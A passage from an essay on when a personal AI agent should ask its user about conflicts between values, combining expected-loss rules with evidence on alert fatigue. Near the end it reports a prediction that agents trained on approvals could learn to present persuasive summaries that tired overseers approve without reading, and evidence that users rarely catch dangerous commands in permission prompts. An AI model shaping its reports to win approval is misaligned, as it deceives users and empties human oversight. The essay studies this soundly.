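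*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), an earlier study of a programming assistant, counted 398 unprompted offers. Users took up 53%, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Offers made at breaks between subtasks worked best overall, but users ignored about half of the ones that followed each completed block of code, because they came so often. The end of a meeting is probably a good time for Maya's agent to ask, but asking after every email would be too frequent.

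A calendar can show when Maya's meeting ends but not what she plans to do next. This matters because in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers who used an assistant for a week felt its timing was good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment. Models still have trouble picking the right moment, and in *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a test based on group chats, they tended to speak too early.

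People forgive bad timing when the message is relevant to what they are doing. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant that guides people through practical tasks step by step. Three of its 20 test users mentioned interruptions in the middle of a step but found them acceptable because they were early reminders about the task at hand. A question about Maya's father while she is preparing a client presentation would be unrelated to her task, so this reason for accepting an interruption would not apply.

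None of these studies tested interruptions that raised a conflict between people's own values. Maya can put a code suggestion out of her mind, but a question about the launch may stay with her all afternoon, so it could disrupt her more than any of the interruptions measured here.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p. Let L be the harm to the user from a wrong guess, and let C be the burden of a question, including the interruption and the time she takes to answer.

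If the agent guesses, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, and her answer is right, she pays C and nothing else. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > C

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the same rule as a limit on confidence:

p < 1 − C/L

If a mistake would be 100 times as bad for the user as being asked a question, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99% sure it is right. It should never ask when a mistake would be no worse than the question.

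The reasoning goes back to LookOut, the 1999 scheduling program. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes how it decided when to step in. After reading an email, it estimated the probability g that the user wanted to schedule something. The expected utility of acting was

g × W + (1 − g) × N

where W is the value of acting when the user wants help, and N the value of acting when the user doesn't. A matching formula gives the expected utility of doing nothing. On a graph with the probability along the bottom, each formula is a straight line, and the point where the lines cross is a threshold. Above it, acting is better.

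Horvitz then added asking as a third option. A needless question is usually less annoying than a needless action, but when the user does want help, asking is slower than helping. The program therefore needed two thresholds. It did nothing when the probability that the user wanted help was low, asked when it was in the middle, and acted when it was high. The rule above gives the upper threshold in the simple case where a correct guess puts no burden on the user and a question is always the same burden.

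LookOut also took the user's attention into account. People spent longer reading long messages before they wanted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user didn't answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could set both thresholds.

Later work on proactive agents still builds on this. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), for example, cites Horvitz and gives a retail assistant five possible moves, including holding back. But Maya's agent has to guess which of two things she wants more, while LookOut only had to guess whether its user wanted to schedule something.

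### The launch and the weekly call

Putting numbers on Maya's conflicts requires measuring the losses and the questions in the same unit. One option is minutes of her time, so a loss of 3,000 means she would give up 50 hours to undo the mistake. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she would accept the launch. Wrongly accepting would cost her 3,000 and wrongly declining 2,000. The expected losses are then

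accept: 0.3 × 3,000 = 900

decline: 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,400

Accepting is the better guess, but its expected loss is 900 minutes. Asking would lose her only 30 minutes, even with a more generous allowance than the often-cited 23 minutes for recovering from an interruption. The agent should therefore ask. It could skip the question only if it put the chance that she would accept above 99% or below 1.5%.

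For the weekly call, suppose the agent is 90% sure that she would keep the call and decline the meeting. Suppose also that a wrong guess means a loss of 20 and a question means a loss of 5. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is less than 5, so the agent should decide without asking her. Asking would be worthwhile only if the agent were less than 75% sure.

The next table changes one input at a time.

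| Case | Expected loss of the best guess | Cost of asking | What the rule says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, as above | 900 | 30 | Ask |
| The agent is 95% sure she would accept | 150 | 30 | Ask |
| The question costs ten times as much | 900 | 300 | Ask |
| She can withdraw her acceptance within a week, at a cost of 90 | 27 | 30 | Settle |
| Weekly call, as above | 2 | 5 | Settle |
| The agent is only 70% sure | 6 | 5 | Ask |
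| The meeting is with a major client, so a mistake costs 100 | 10 | 5 | Ask |
| She is already chatting with the agent, so a question costs 1 | 2 | 1 | Ask |

The agent should ask about the launch even if the question took up a whole working day of Maya's time, so the research on interruptions barely affects that decision. The decision about the weekly call is much closer, and a modest change in any input can reverse it. Using the 23-minute figure here would therefore be a mistake for a designer. If every question took 23 minutes, asking about the call would never be worthwhile, because a wrong guess loses only 20 minutes.

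Reversibility matters because it lowers L. Suppose Maya notices a wrong guess in time with probability r, and undoing it costs her u. The loss from a wrong guess is then

L′ = ru + (1 − r)L

If the agent lists the declined meeting in a summary the evening before, she might notice a mistake 80% of the time and spend 3 minutes fixing it. The average loss from a mistake then falls from 20 minutes to 6.4 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20), and the expected loss falls from 2 minutes to 0.64. Reporting the choice is better than settling it silently if the line takes her less than 1.36 minutes to read.

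Delay usually raises C. Suppose there is a chance d that the manager gives the launch to somebody else before Maya replies. There is a 0.7 chance that she wanted it, and losing it would then cost her 2,000, so the total cost of asking is

30 + d × 0.7 × 2,000 = 30 + 1,400d

Asking is still better than guessing if d is below about 0.62. If a holding note to the manager cuts d from 0.5 to 0.1, the cost of asking falls from 730 to 170.

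When nothing is urgent, a short delay can make the question less disruptive. If the disruption to Maya rates 30 in the middle of a meeting and 10 at lunch, and her manager can wait until tomorrow, the agent should ask at lunch.

The formula also shows where the rule clashes with the test for reserved decisions. If d were 0.7, the rule would tell the agent to accept the launch for Maya, although that decision is hers. This happens because the rule assumes that a correct guess costs her nothing. One could add a term R for what she loses when someone else makes the choice, even correctly:

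(1 − p)L + R > C

If R were greater than C, the agent would then ask her even when it was certain of her answer. But nobody knows how to measure R in minutes, and I think it is better to leave reserved decisions out of the calculation. The agent should always bring them to her and use the numbers only to choose when. If the deadline will pass before she can answer, it can take the option that is easiest to reverse and tell her at once, much as a lawyer may do in the middle of a trial.

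### The value of a partial answer

The simple rule assumes that one question settles everything, but many questions only narrow things down. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned a more general version of the rule into a method for language-model agents. It works as follows:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility θ a probability b(θ).
2. It works out the value of acting now, which is the expected utility of the best available action a: V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ)U(θ, a).
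3. For each question q it could ask, it predicts how likely each answer y is, and how that answer would change the probabilities to b_y.
4. It calculates how much better its action would be on average after hearing the answer: VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b)V(b_y) − V(b).
5. It subtracts the cost of a question, c. If the best question still has a positive value, the model asks it and starts again with the new probabilities. Otherwise it acts.

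Maya's agent could use this to choose between two questions about the launch. One is "Did you promise Dad you'd be there yourself?", which would take her 5 minutes. Suppose she is equally likely to say yes or no. If she says no, the chance that she would accept rises to 0.95, and the expected loss falls to 150. If she says yes, the chance drops to 0.45, so declining becomes the better guess, with an expected loss of 900. The average expected loss after asking is 525, compared with 900 for guessing now, so asking saves 375, or 370 after subtracting the 5 minutes it takes.

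Asking her directly whether she wants the launch removes the whole 900 and adds 30 for the interruption, for a net benefit of 870. The agent should therefore ask about the launch. A question about the promise is easier to answer, but it would leave the agent to decide about her career.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models. In one test, the model played Twenty Questions, where it had to guess either one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, for 10 points. In another, it had to predict which of three flights a user would choose, based on the user's choices in five earlier rounds. The last test was online shopping with incomplete requests, such as "buy a t-shirt" with no size or colour.

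They compared it with four simpler approaches: never asking, always asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a set level. The weakness of the last approach is that it requires the same confidence about an animal as about a disease that is worth ten times as much.

According to Dong and colleagues, their method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions. They also varied the cost of a question in Twenty Questions. These are the average rewards for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

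| Cost per question | Best simpler approach | Its reward | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence level | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence level | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions every time | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence level | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The first three results are better than they look, because the researchers tried nine settings of the simpler approaches at each cost and kept the best, while their own method had nothing to tune. But their method lost at the two highest costs, and at 0.20 it did worse than an agent that never asked. It must have asked questions that weren't worth the interruption. For a personal agent, a high cost of asking is like having a very busy user.

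The method has other limits. The researchers supplied the possible questions in advance and applied the same penalty to each, although a tenth question in a row would annoy most people more than the first. Every task also had a right answer. The flight test comes closest to Maya's situation because its users cared about eight features, such as price and number of stops, but each user had a fixed formula for weighing them against each other.

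### Where the estimates come from

L is a judgment about the user's values, so the rule is less objective than it looks. To set the loss at 3,000 for wrongly accepting the launch and 2,000 for wrongly declining it, the agent has to compare the harm to Maya's father with the harm to her career, which is the conflict it was trying to resolve.

An agent that favours work would underestimate the loss from missing the rehabilitation. If it put that loss at 90 instead of 3,000, the expected loss from accepting would be 27, and it would accept without asking. An agent with the preference for growth that Chen and colleagues found would tend to ask least in the conflicts where that preference does the most damage. A partial remedy is to try a range of losses, as with the range of weights, and consult the user whenever any reasonable estimate justifies a question.

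The estimate of p can be wrong too. Suppose the agent is 99.5% sure that Maya would accept the launch, but is right only 70% of the time when it is that sure. It calculates an expected loss of 15 minutes and accepts, but the true expected loss is 900 minutes. Dong and colleagues found their models' confidence reasonable for animals but less reliable for diseases, the high-stakes half of the game. An underconfident agent may ask about the launch needlessly, but that wastes at most 30 minutes, while the overconfident agent loses 870 more minutes on average than if it had asked. It therefore makes sense for the agent to discount its confidence when the stakes are high.

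More fundamentally, the rule assumes that one choice is right. If the launch and the rehabilitation are incommensurable for Maya, neither choice would be a mistake. The 0.7 might still predict what she would choose, but L, read literally, would be zero, so the agent would choose for her as if she were indifferent. This is harmless for a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, where Wang would allow a coin toss, but clearly wrong for the launch.

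If Maya might need an evening to decide, the rule would also count that time as a reason not to ask her. For a large choice like this, the agent should use the test for reserved decisions instead.

### Risk on someone else's behalf

The rule also treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to a certain small loss when the expected losses are the same. At 99% confidence, guessing about the launch carries a 1% chance of losing 3,000, while asking means a certain loss of 30. The rule rates these two options equally, but Maya might prefer one of them.

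*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers from the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that an agent needs to know how its user feels about risk. In one example, Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner. Both value a meal at a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as one at a mediocre place that takes bookings, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate tries his luck, while Kate books the mediocre place. Since they agree about the values and the probabilities, an assistant that knew only those would serve one of them badly.

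Most people are more like Kate. The papers cite an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, in which people can give up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Most accept the swap if that 11% chance is all they have, but refuse it if they start with a certain $1 million, because the swap would then leave them with a 1% chance of getting nothing. No fixed value for each sum of money can explain both choices.

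Asking is usually the safe option, since it replaces a possible large loss with a certain small one, so a cautious user would want more questions than the rule recommends. A crude way to include this is to multiply the loss by a number k greater than 1:

k(1 − p)L > C

With k = 3, the weekly call changes from "settle" to "ask", because 3 × 2 = 6 is more than 5. For the launch, the agent would have to be about 99.7% sure before it could accept without asking.

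Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. A "proxy agent" represents its user and should copy the user's attitude, while the developer of an "off-the-shelf tool" sets or tightly limits the tool's attitude. Maya's agent answers her manager in her name, so it looks more like a proxy. Copying her attitude is difficult, though, because people's choices in hypothetical gambles don't predict their actual choices well. Her habits, such as whether she pays extra for refundable tickets, may be a better guide.

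Maya may want her agent to be more cautious about the launch than about small clashes. It settles hundreds of small clashes a year, and its occasional mistakes about them will roughly average out, so she loses little if it ignores risk there and asks less. The launch happens only once, so a wrong answer to her manager won't average out.

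## Keeping questions few enough to be read: evidence from clinical alerts

The rule for a single question assumes that Maya will read the question. If her agent asks too often, she will start tapping "yes" without reading, whether the question is about the launch or a choice of train. Each new question therefore makes the others less useful, and an agent will miss this if it considers them one at a time.

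Alert fatigue is when people pay less attention to warnings or questions as the number of them grows. Nobody seems to have measured it for questions about people's own values, but hospitals have tracked how doctors respond to drug warnings since the 1990s.

### How a prescribing alert works

When a hospital doctor orders a drug on a computer, a program checks the order against the patient's record for allergies, interactions with other drugs, duplicate orders, unusual doses and poor kidney function. If it finds a problem, it interrupts the doctor with an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list. The override rate is the share of alerts that recipients dismiss without following.

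Weak evidence of risk can trigger an alert. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) studied ten years of allergy warnings about opioid painkillers at two Boston hospitals. A recorded allergy to codeine triggered an alert for codeine and for related drugs such as oxycodone. Matches with related drugs produced 87% of the alerts. Many of the recorded "allergies" were only side effects, such as nausea. A doctor ordering a different opioid could therefore get a warning because the patient had felt sick after taking codeine years earlier.

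Hospitals have reason to warn too often, because a missing warning could kill a patient, while a needless one takes a doctor a few seconds. Almost any new warning therefore looks worth adding. Makers of personal agents are under pressure to have them ask less, because users complain about too many questions. But an agent that asked Maya about everything that might affect her father would make the hospitals' mistake of interrupting too often.

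### What an override means

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of how doctors respond to these alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists, doctors and other reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

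An override is therefore not always an error, and a high override rate doesn't show whether doctors are ignoring good warnings or rejecting bad ones. One reviewed study of outpatients shows this especially clearly. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate, assuming that the overrides they checked were typical.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly dismissed |
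|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. If the hospital had looked only at override rates, it might have removed both types.

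Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. The alerts and patients differed, and the reviewers' standards probably did too. For example, "will monitor" is a good reason only if the doctor then monitors the patient.

The same problem arises if Maya approves everything her agent proposes. The proposals may be so good that the agent didn't need to ask, or she may have stopped reading them. The agent can't tell which from her approvals alone.

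### Nearly every allergy alert overridden

Topaz and colleagues found that doctors overrode a growing share of the opioid alerts, from 85.1% at the start of the period to 89.7% in 2013. The share of alerts doctors followed therefore fell by almost a third, from 14.9% to 10.3%. Over the same years, the number of these alerts rose from 10,500 to 55,048 a year.

The increase in alerts may have caused some of this, but the study can't show that it did. Doctors were prescribing more opioids throughout the United States, perhaps to more patients who had already taken them safely.

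Doctors overrode alerts almost as often when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (87.8%) as when it was not (89%). They paid more attention to how closely the drug matched the allergy, overriding about three-quarters of alerts for exact matches and over 90% of those for looser matches.

A newer study, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), reports an even higher override rate. Doctors and other prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. In 52%, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded, which suggests that the hospital already had evidence that the drug was safe for that patient.

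Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts. But they note that the patients may have received the drug before because somebody dismissed an earlier alert without reading it. Doctors at the hospital said informally that they often saw the alerts coming and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default one. A record that a patient received a drug doesn't prove that anyone considered the risk, or that the patient tolerated it.

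An agent that learned from Maya's past answers could make the same mistake. If she approved three changes to the weekly call without much thought while walking between meetings, the agent might conclude that she doesn't mind moving it. It might then stop asking, and she would no longer have the chance to consider later changes.

In preliminary interviews, doctors at the Boston hospitals told Topaz and colleagues that they were reluctant to change a patient's allergy list because they saw this as the job of the patient's regular doctor. Maya is equally unlikely to correct her agent's notes, so the agent has to notice for itself when a question has become pointless.

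### Too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones

Doctors might ignore alerts because they get too many or because most are irrelevant. An agent has to limit even its good questions if the problem is the number, but not if the problem is irrelevance.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined both explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers had too many alerts to judge the relevance of each, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats.

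The data supported both explanations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. Both estimates come from a single model, so each holds the other factor constant. By these estimates, raising the share of repeats by about 17 percentage points reduces acceptance as much as adding one reminder to every visit.

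Part of the 30% fall may reflect limited time rather than inattention. A clinician who has time to act on only a fixed number of reminders will accept a smaller share when more arrive. Going from three reminders to four would then lower the acceptance rate by 25%, even if the clinician read all of them. A 30% fall implies that clinicians act on about 7% fewer reminders in total when a fourth is added. The estimate isn't precise enough to establish this, but it illustrates how an extra question could leave Maya making fewer real decisions.

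Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert over time. They followed six new reminders and found no general decline in responses. Only responses to a flu vaccine reminder clearly dropped, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season. But an earlier study they cite found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

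The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference either. The results for drug alerts were in the same direction as those for reminders but less certain, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts and that rate could hardly fall further. The study was also observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

Other evidence on the effect of volume is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship between alert volume and override rate across hospitals. They also cite a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues that sent public health messages by email, fax or text. The odds that people remembered what a message said fell by 41% with each additional message per week.

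Doctors complain mostly about relevance and timing. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one doctor described dismissing a reminder to update a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when the doctor had opened the record for another reason. The same doctor would have welcomed an alert that all of a patient's blood tests were back, because keeping track of them took so much thought. Some people reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that people are still paying attention.

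Repeated questions are the easiest for a personal agent to cut. When clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed about 88% of its later repeats. If Maya ignores a question on Tuesday about her call, asking it again on Wednesday is unlikely to help. The agent should ask again only if something has changed, such as the organiser's deadline for an answer.

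### Ranking, blocking and removing alerts

Hospitals have tried to get doctors to read the alerts that matter by making serious warnings look and work differently from minor ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One showed the alerts in tiers by severity, while the other showed them all alike. Doctors followed 29% of the alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other.

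Doctors followed 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without them. The 100% is weak evidence of attention, because the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers were "hard stops", which don't allow the doctor to continue with the order. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, since doctors could still override them. Doctors followed 29% of these at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. Nobody assigned the tiers at random, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

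Maya's agent could use tiers too. It might send a notification about the launch, put a less urgent question in the evening summary, and report its choice of train without asking. But tiers work only if the agent ranks conflicts well, because Maya will learn to ignore the "urgent" label if every question has it.

Replacing warnings that people click through with hard stops can be dangerous. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that aimed to stop doctors from ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. The researchers assigned 1,971 clinicians either to a near-total block on the combination or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacist or entering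 one specific medical reason.

Clinicians gave up the order, at least for the next ten minutes, in 57% of cases with the block and 13.5% without it. The block's effect weakened after the first three months, but the two groups still differed at the end.

But the block also delayed or prevented treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who needed it as a preventive measure never got it. Two others went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. The researchers checked the records and found no infection or clot that these delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board still ended the trial early. The same board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the block.

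For an agent, the equivalent is to do nothing until the user answers. If Maya's agent stopped handling any messages about the launch until she decided, it would get her attention, but her manager might need a flight number or a budget figure in the meantime. The agent should delay only the steps that would commit her, and take a holding action if one is available.

The third approach is to remove low-value alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were removed. Some of this modest fall would have happened even if nobody read the remaining alerts more carefully, because removing the alerts that people override most lowers the overall override rate.

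*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a better test, in nine Dutch intensive care units with 9,887 patients. The units switched in random order to a system that displayed only high-risk drug interactions. The researchers measured how often patients received dangerous combinations, which matters more than how often doctors click "accept". After adjustment for differences between patients and units, the number of dangerous combinations fell by 12%.

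This trial is the best evidence that fewer alerts can protect patients better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing alerts. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The trial introduced high-risk alerts in the other four, so the 12% combines the benefits of removing alerts in some units and adding them in others.

### How much good the alerts do

Alerts in general have smaller effects than one might expect. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials of on-screen advice for doctors, covering 1.2 million patients. The advice raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average, and by 4.4 points for prescribing. In a typical control group, about 39% of patients received that care, so even with the advice more than half did not.

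The effects on health were smaller still. In the 30 trials that reported results such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 points.

Results varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported improvements of 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues couldn't explain most of the variation. Systems that made doctors give a reason for ignoring the advice did better by 4.8 points, although that estimate is very uncertain. Only 17 trials tested advice designed or delivered with alert fatigue in mind, and any advantage they had over the rest could be due to chance.

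A newer review is more positive. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that prescribing improved in 58 of 69 studies. The rate was about 89% in the non-randomised studies but 62% (8 of 13) in the randomised trials. Most of the studies also failed the reviewers' quality criteria.

These reviews suggest that adding a question doesn't always help. But alerts did improve care somewhat, so the reviews don't support removing questions indiscriminately either. Agent designers should expect the average question to achieve little, and should put most of their effort into finding the few that achieve a lot.

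### The same pattern with coding agents

Coding agents also ask their users for approval, often before each command they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, just as most overridden allergy alerts were probably irrelevant, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

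To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

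The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest. And Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it published the figures to promote a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check. But even the early rate of 17% is very low for a safeguard.

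Users do look more closely at some requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A question about Maya's launch is more like a plan, because it concerns what she wants to achieve, while a request to buy a train ticket is more like a permission. This gives some hope that people will read questions about their values.

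But Anthropic didn't compare plans and permissions in an experiment. Plans are longer and probably less frequent, and a user may reject one just to change a detail. The higher rejection rate for plans could reflect the number of prompts, their content or the quality of the plans. If people read plans because they are rare, an agent that asked about values ten times a day would lose that advantage.

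*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that this is a general problem with relying on people to supervise agents, which it summarizes as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to approve actions quickly while keeping track of what the agent is doing and why. According to the paper, people stop paying close attention after many approvals in a row, and heavy use of the agent also weakens the skills they need to spot mistakes.

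They also predict, without experimental evidence, that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, agents may learn to present smooth, confident summaries that tired people approve. Maya's agent, for example, might learn to describe the launch in whatever way got the fastest "yes".

Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating people's attention as scarce and asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgment. Limits set in advance and automated checks can handle much of the rest. This recommendation is consistent with reserving some decisions for the user.

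Some of their other proposals suit companies better than personal use. A company can have its reviewers work in shifts, but Maya can't pass a question about her father to a colleague. A company can also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers. If Maya's agent invented a job offer to check whether she was reading, she would have good reason to stop trusting it.

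A less intrusive option is to track how long she takes to answer. If she used to spend 20 seconds on a question and now approves every proposal within two seconds, the agent is probably asking too often. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also surveillance, and that someone could use the data for other purposes. A personal agent could reduce that risk by keeping the timings on her phone and using them only to ask fewer questions.

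### A question budget

The agent can allow for limited attention by choosing all of a week's questions together. Suppose Maya's agent finds five conflicts this week. The benefit of asking about each is the loss that her answer would prevent, measured in minutes of her time as before:

- **900:** whether to lead the launch
- **200:** whether to attend a client dinner on her father's birthday
- **60:** whether to skip an evening course for a friend's concert
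- **20:** whether to take a cheaper train that gets her home after dinner
- **10:** whether to take a meeting with a major client during the weekly call

Suppose, for simplicity, that each question takes 5 minutes of her time. All five are then worth asking under the single-question rule, because even the smallest benefit is worth twice that time.

Now suppose that the more questions she gets, the less carefully she reads each one. With n questions, she reads each properly with probability 1 − 0.08n, and a question she doesn't read properly brings no benefit. If the agent starts with the most valuable questions, the net benefit is

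(1 − 0.08n) × (total benefit of the n questions) − 5n

| Questions | Chance that she reads each properly | Total benefit if she reads them all | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 900 | 823 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1,100 | 914 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1,160 | 867 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1,180 | 782 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1,190 | 689 |

Asking two questions is best, although all five pass the single-question rule. Asking all five would leave Maya worse off than asking only about the launch.

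The third question shows why. She would read it properly 76% of the time, so its own benefit is 0.76 × 60, or about 46. It takes 5 minutes of her time and makes her 8 percentage points less likely to read the first two, which are worth 1,100 together. That loses another 88, for a total loss of 93, so most of the harm from a minor question comes from its effect on the important ones.

The agent should therefore settle the last three conflicts itself and report what it chose. It could also save the question about the concert for a quieter week, if the concert is far enough away. The question would have a net benefit of about 50 if the agent asked it alone, because it wouldn't distract her from anything more important.

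The decay rate of 8 points per question is invented. If the other figures stay the same, asking two questions is still best for any rate between about 4 and 15 points. Asking all five would be best only if each question reduced her attention by less than about 0.4 points.

Baseman and colleagues' trial provides a rough check on the invented rate. In the trial, each extra weekly message lowered the odds of remembering a public health message by 41%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 92% chance of reading a question means odds of 11.5. If each extra question also lowered the odds by 41%, her chance of reading each question would be 87% with two questions, 80% with three, 70% with four and 58% with five. Two questions would still be best. This only checks whether the invented rate is plausible, because remembering a public health message is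 different from reading a question about one's father.

The limit on questions also shouldn't be a fixed number. If all five conflicts were as important as the launch, asking about all five would have a net benefit of 2,675, compared with 2,428 for asking about four. An agent limited to two questions a week would do badly in such a week, and might look for two questions to ask in a week that needed none.

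Reserved decisions complicate the calculation because they belong to Maya whatever the outcome. The launch and the birthday dinner are probably both reserved, so here the budget and the test give the same result. If the third conflict were her brother's request for a loan, the agent would have to ask about that too, and should make room by dropping any questions about decisions that aren't reserved.

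The model applies a single rate to every question, good or bad. This is too simple, because Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that a repeated question does more damage than a new one. A question Maya finds useful might even make her more likely to read the next one. An agent could start with a cautious rate and adjust it as it learns how she responds.

### How far the comparison with hospitals goes

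A drug alert mostly gives a doctor a fact, such as that two drugs interact. The doctor often knows it already, or knows something about the patient that makes it irrelevant. A question about Maya's values concerns her own life, and she may be the only person who can answer it. She is therefore less likely to find it irrelevant, as long as the agent has first looked for the answer itself. Asking her something it could have found in her mail is equivalent to a false alarm.

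A typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study received about 4,200 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year. An agent that asked Maya five questions a week would ask 260 a year, about a twentieth as many. At that rate, she may read the questions much more carefully than a doctor reads alerts, so the agent shouldn't use a hospital's override rate to estimate how often she will ignore it.

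But a value question also takes more thought than a clinical alert. A doctor can decide in seconds that a patient has tolerated codeine before, while Maya may need an evening to decide about the launch. If questions tire people in proportion to the thought they require, five a week could be too many. Studies of clinical alerts can't settle this, because their alerts seldom required anyone to decide what mattered most in their own life.

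Hospitals can also check overrides in a way that an agent cannot, because a pharmacist can review a chart and judge whether a doctor was right to dismiss a warning. If Maya taps "yes" to missing her father's birthday, no expert can tell from the record whether she meant it, and she may not realize she agreed until her father asks when she is coming.

Finally, a doctor has to respond to an alert before continuing with the order, while Maya can leave a question open. She might leave the hardest ones open after reading them because she doesn't want to decide yet. An agent that counts these as ignored could wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about them. It should check how long each decision can wait and keep the options open until then, without adding new minor questions.

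## Putting the question to the user

Once Maya's agent decides to ask her about the launch, it has to choose when to ask and how to word the question. These choices can affect her answer. The table shows reasonable choices for the launch and for the weekly call with her father after the agent has moved it eight weeks in a row.

| Choice | Launch | Weekly call |
|---|---|---|
| Now or later | At her next real break, well before the manager's deadline | This evening |
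| Alone or in a batch | Alone | With the day's other minor questions |
| Open question or proposal | Both options with their consequences, neither preselected | A proposal that she can edit |
| One case or standing rule | This case only | Standing rule |
| Holding action | Thank the manager and find out his deadline | Leave the call in place and mark the meeting as tentative |

### Waiting for a free moment

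If the agent asks at once, Maya has the most time to think. Waiting for a quiet moment disrupts her less and lets the agent check flights first, but a busy person may not have one all day.

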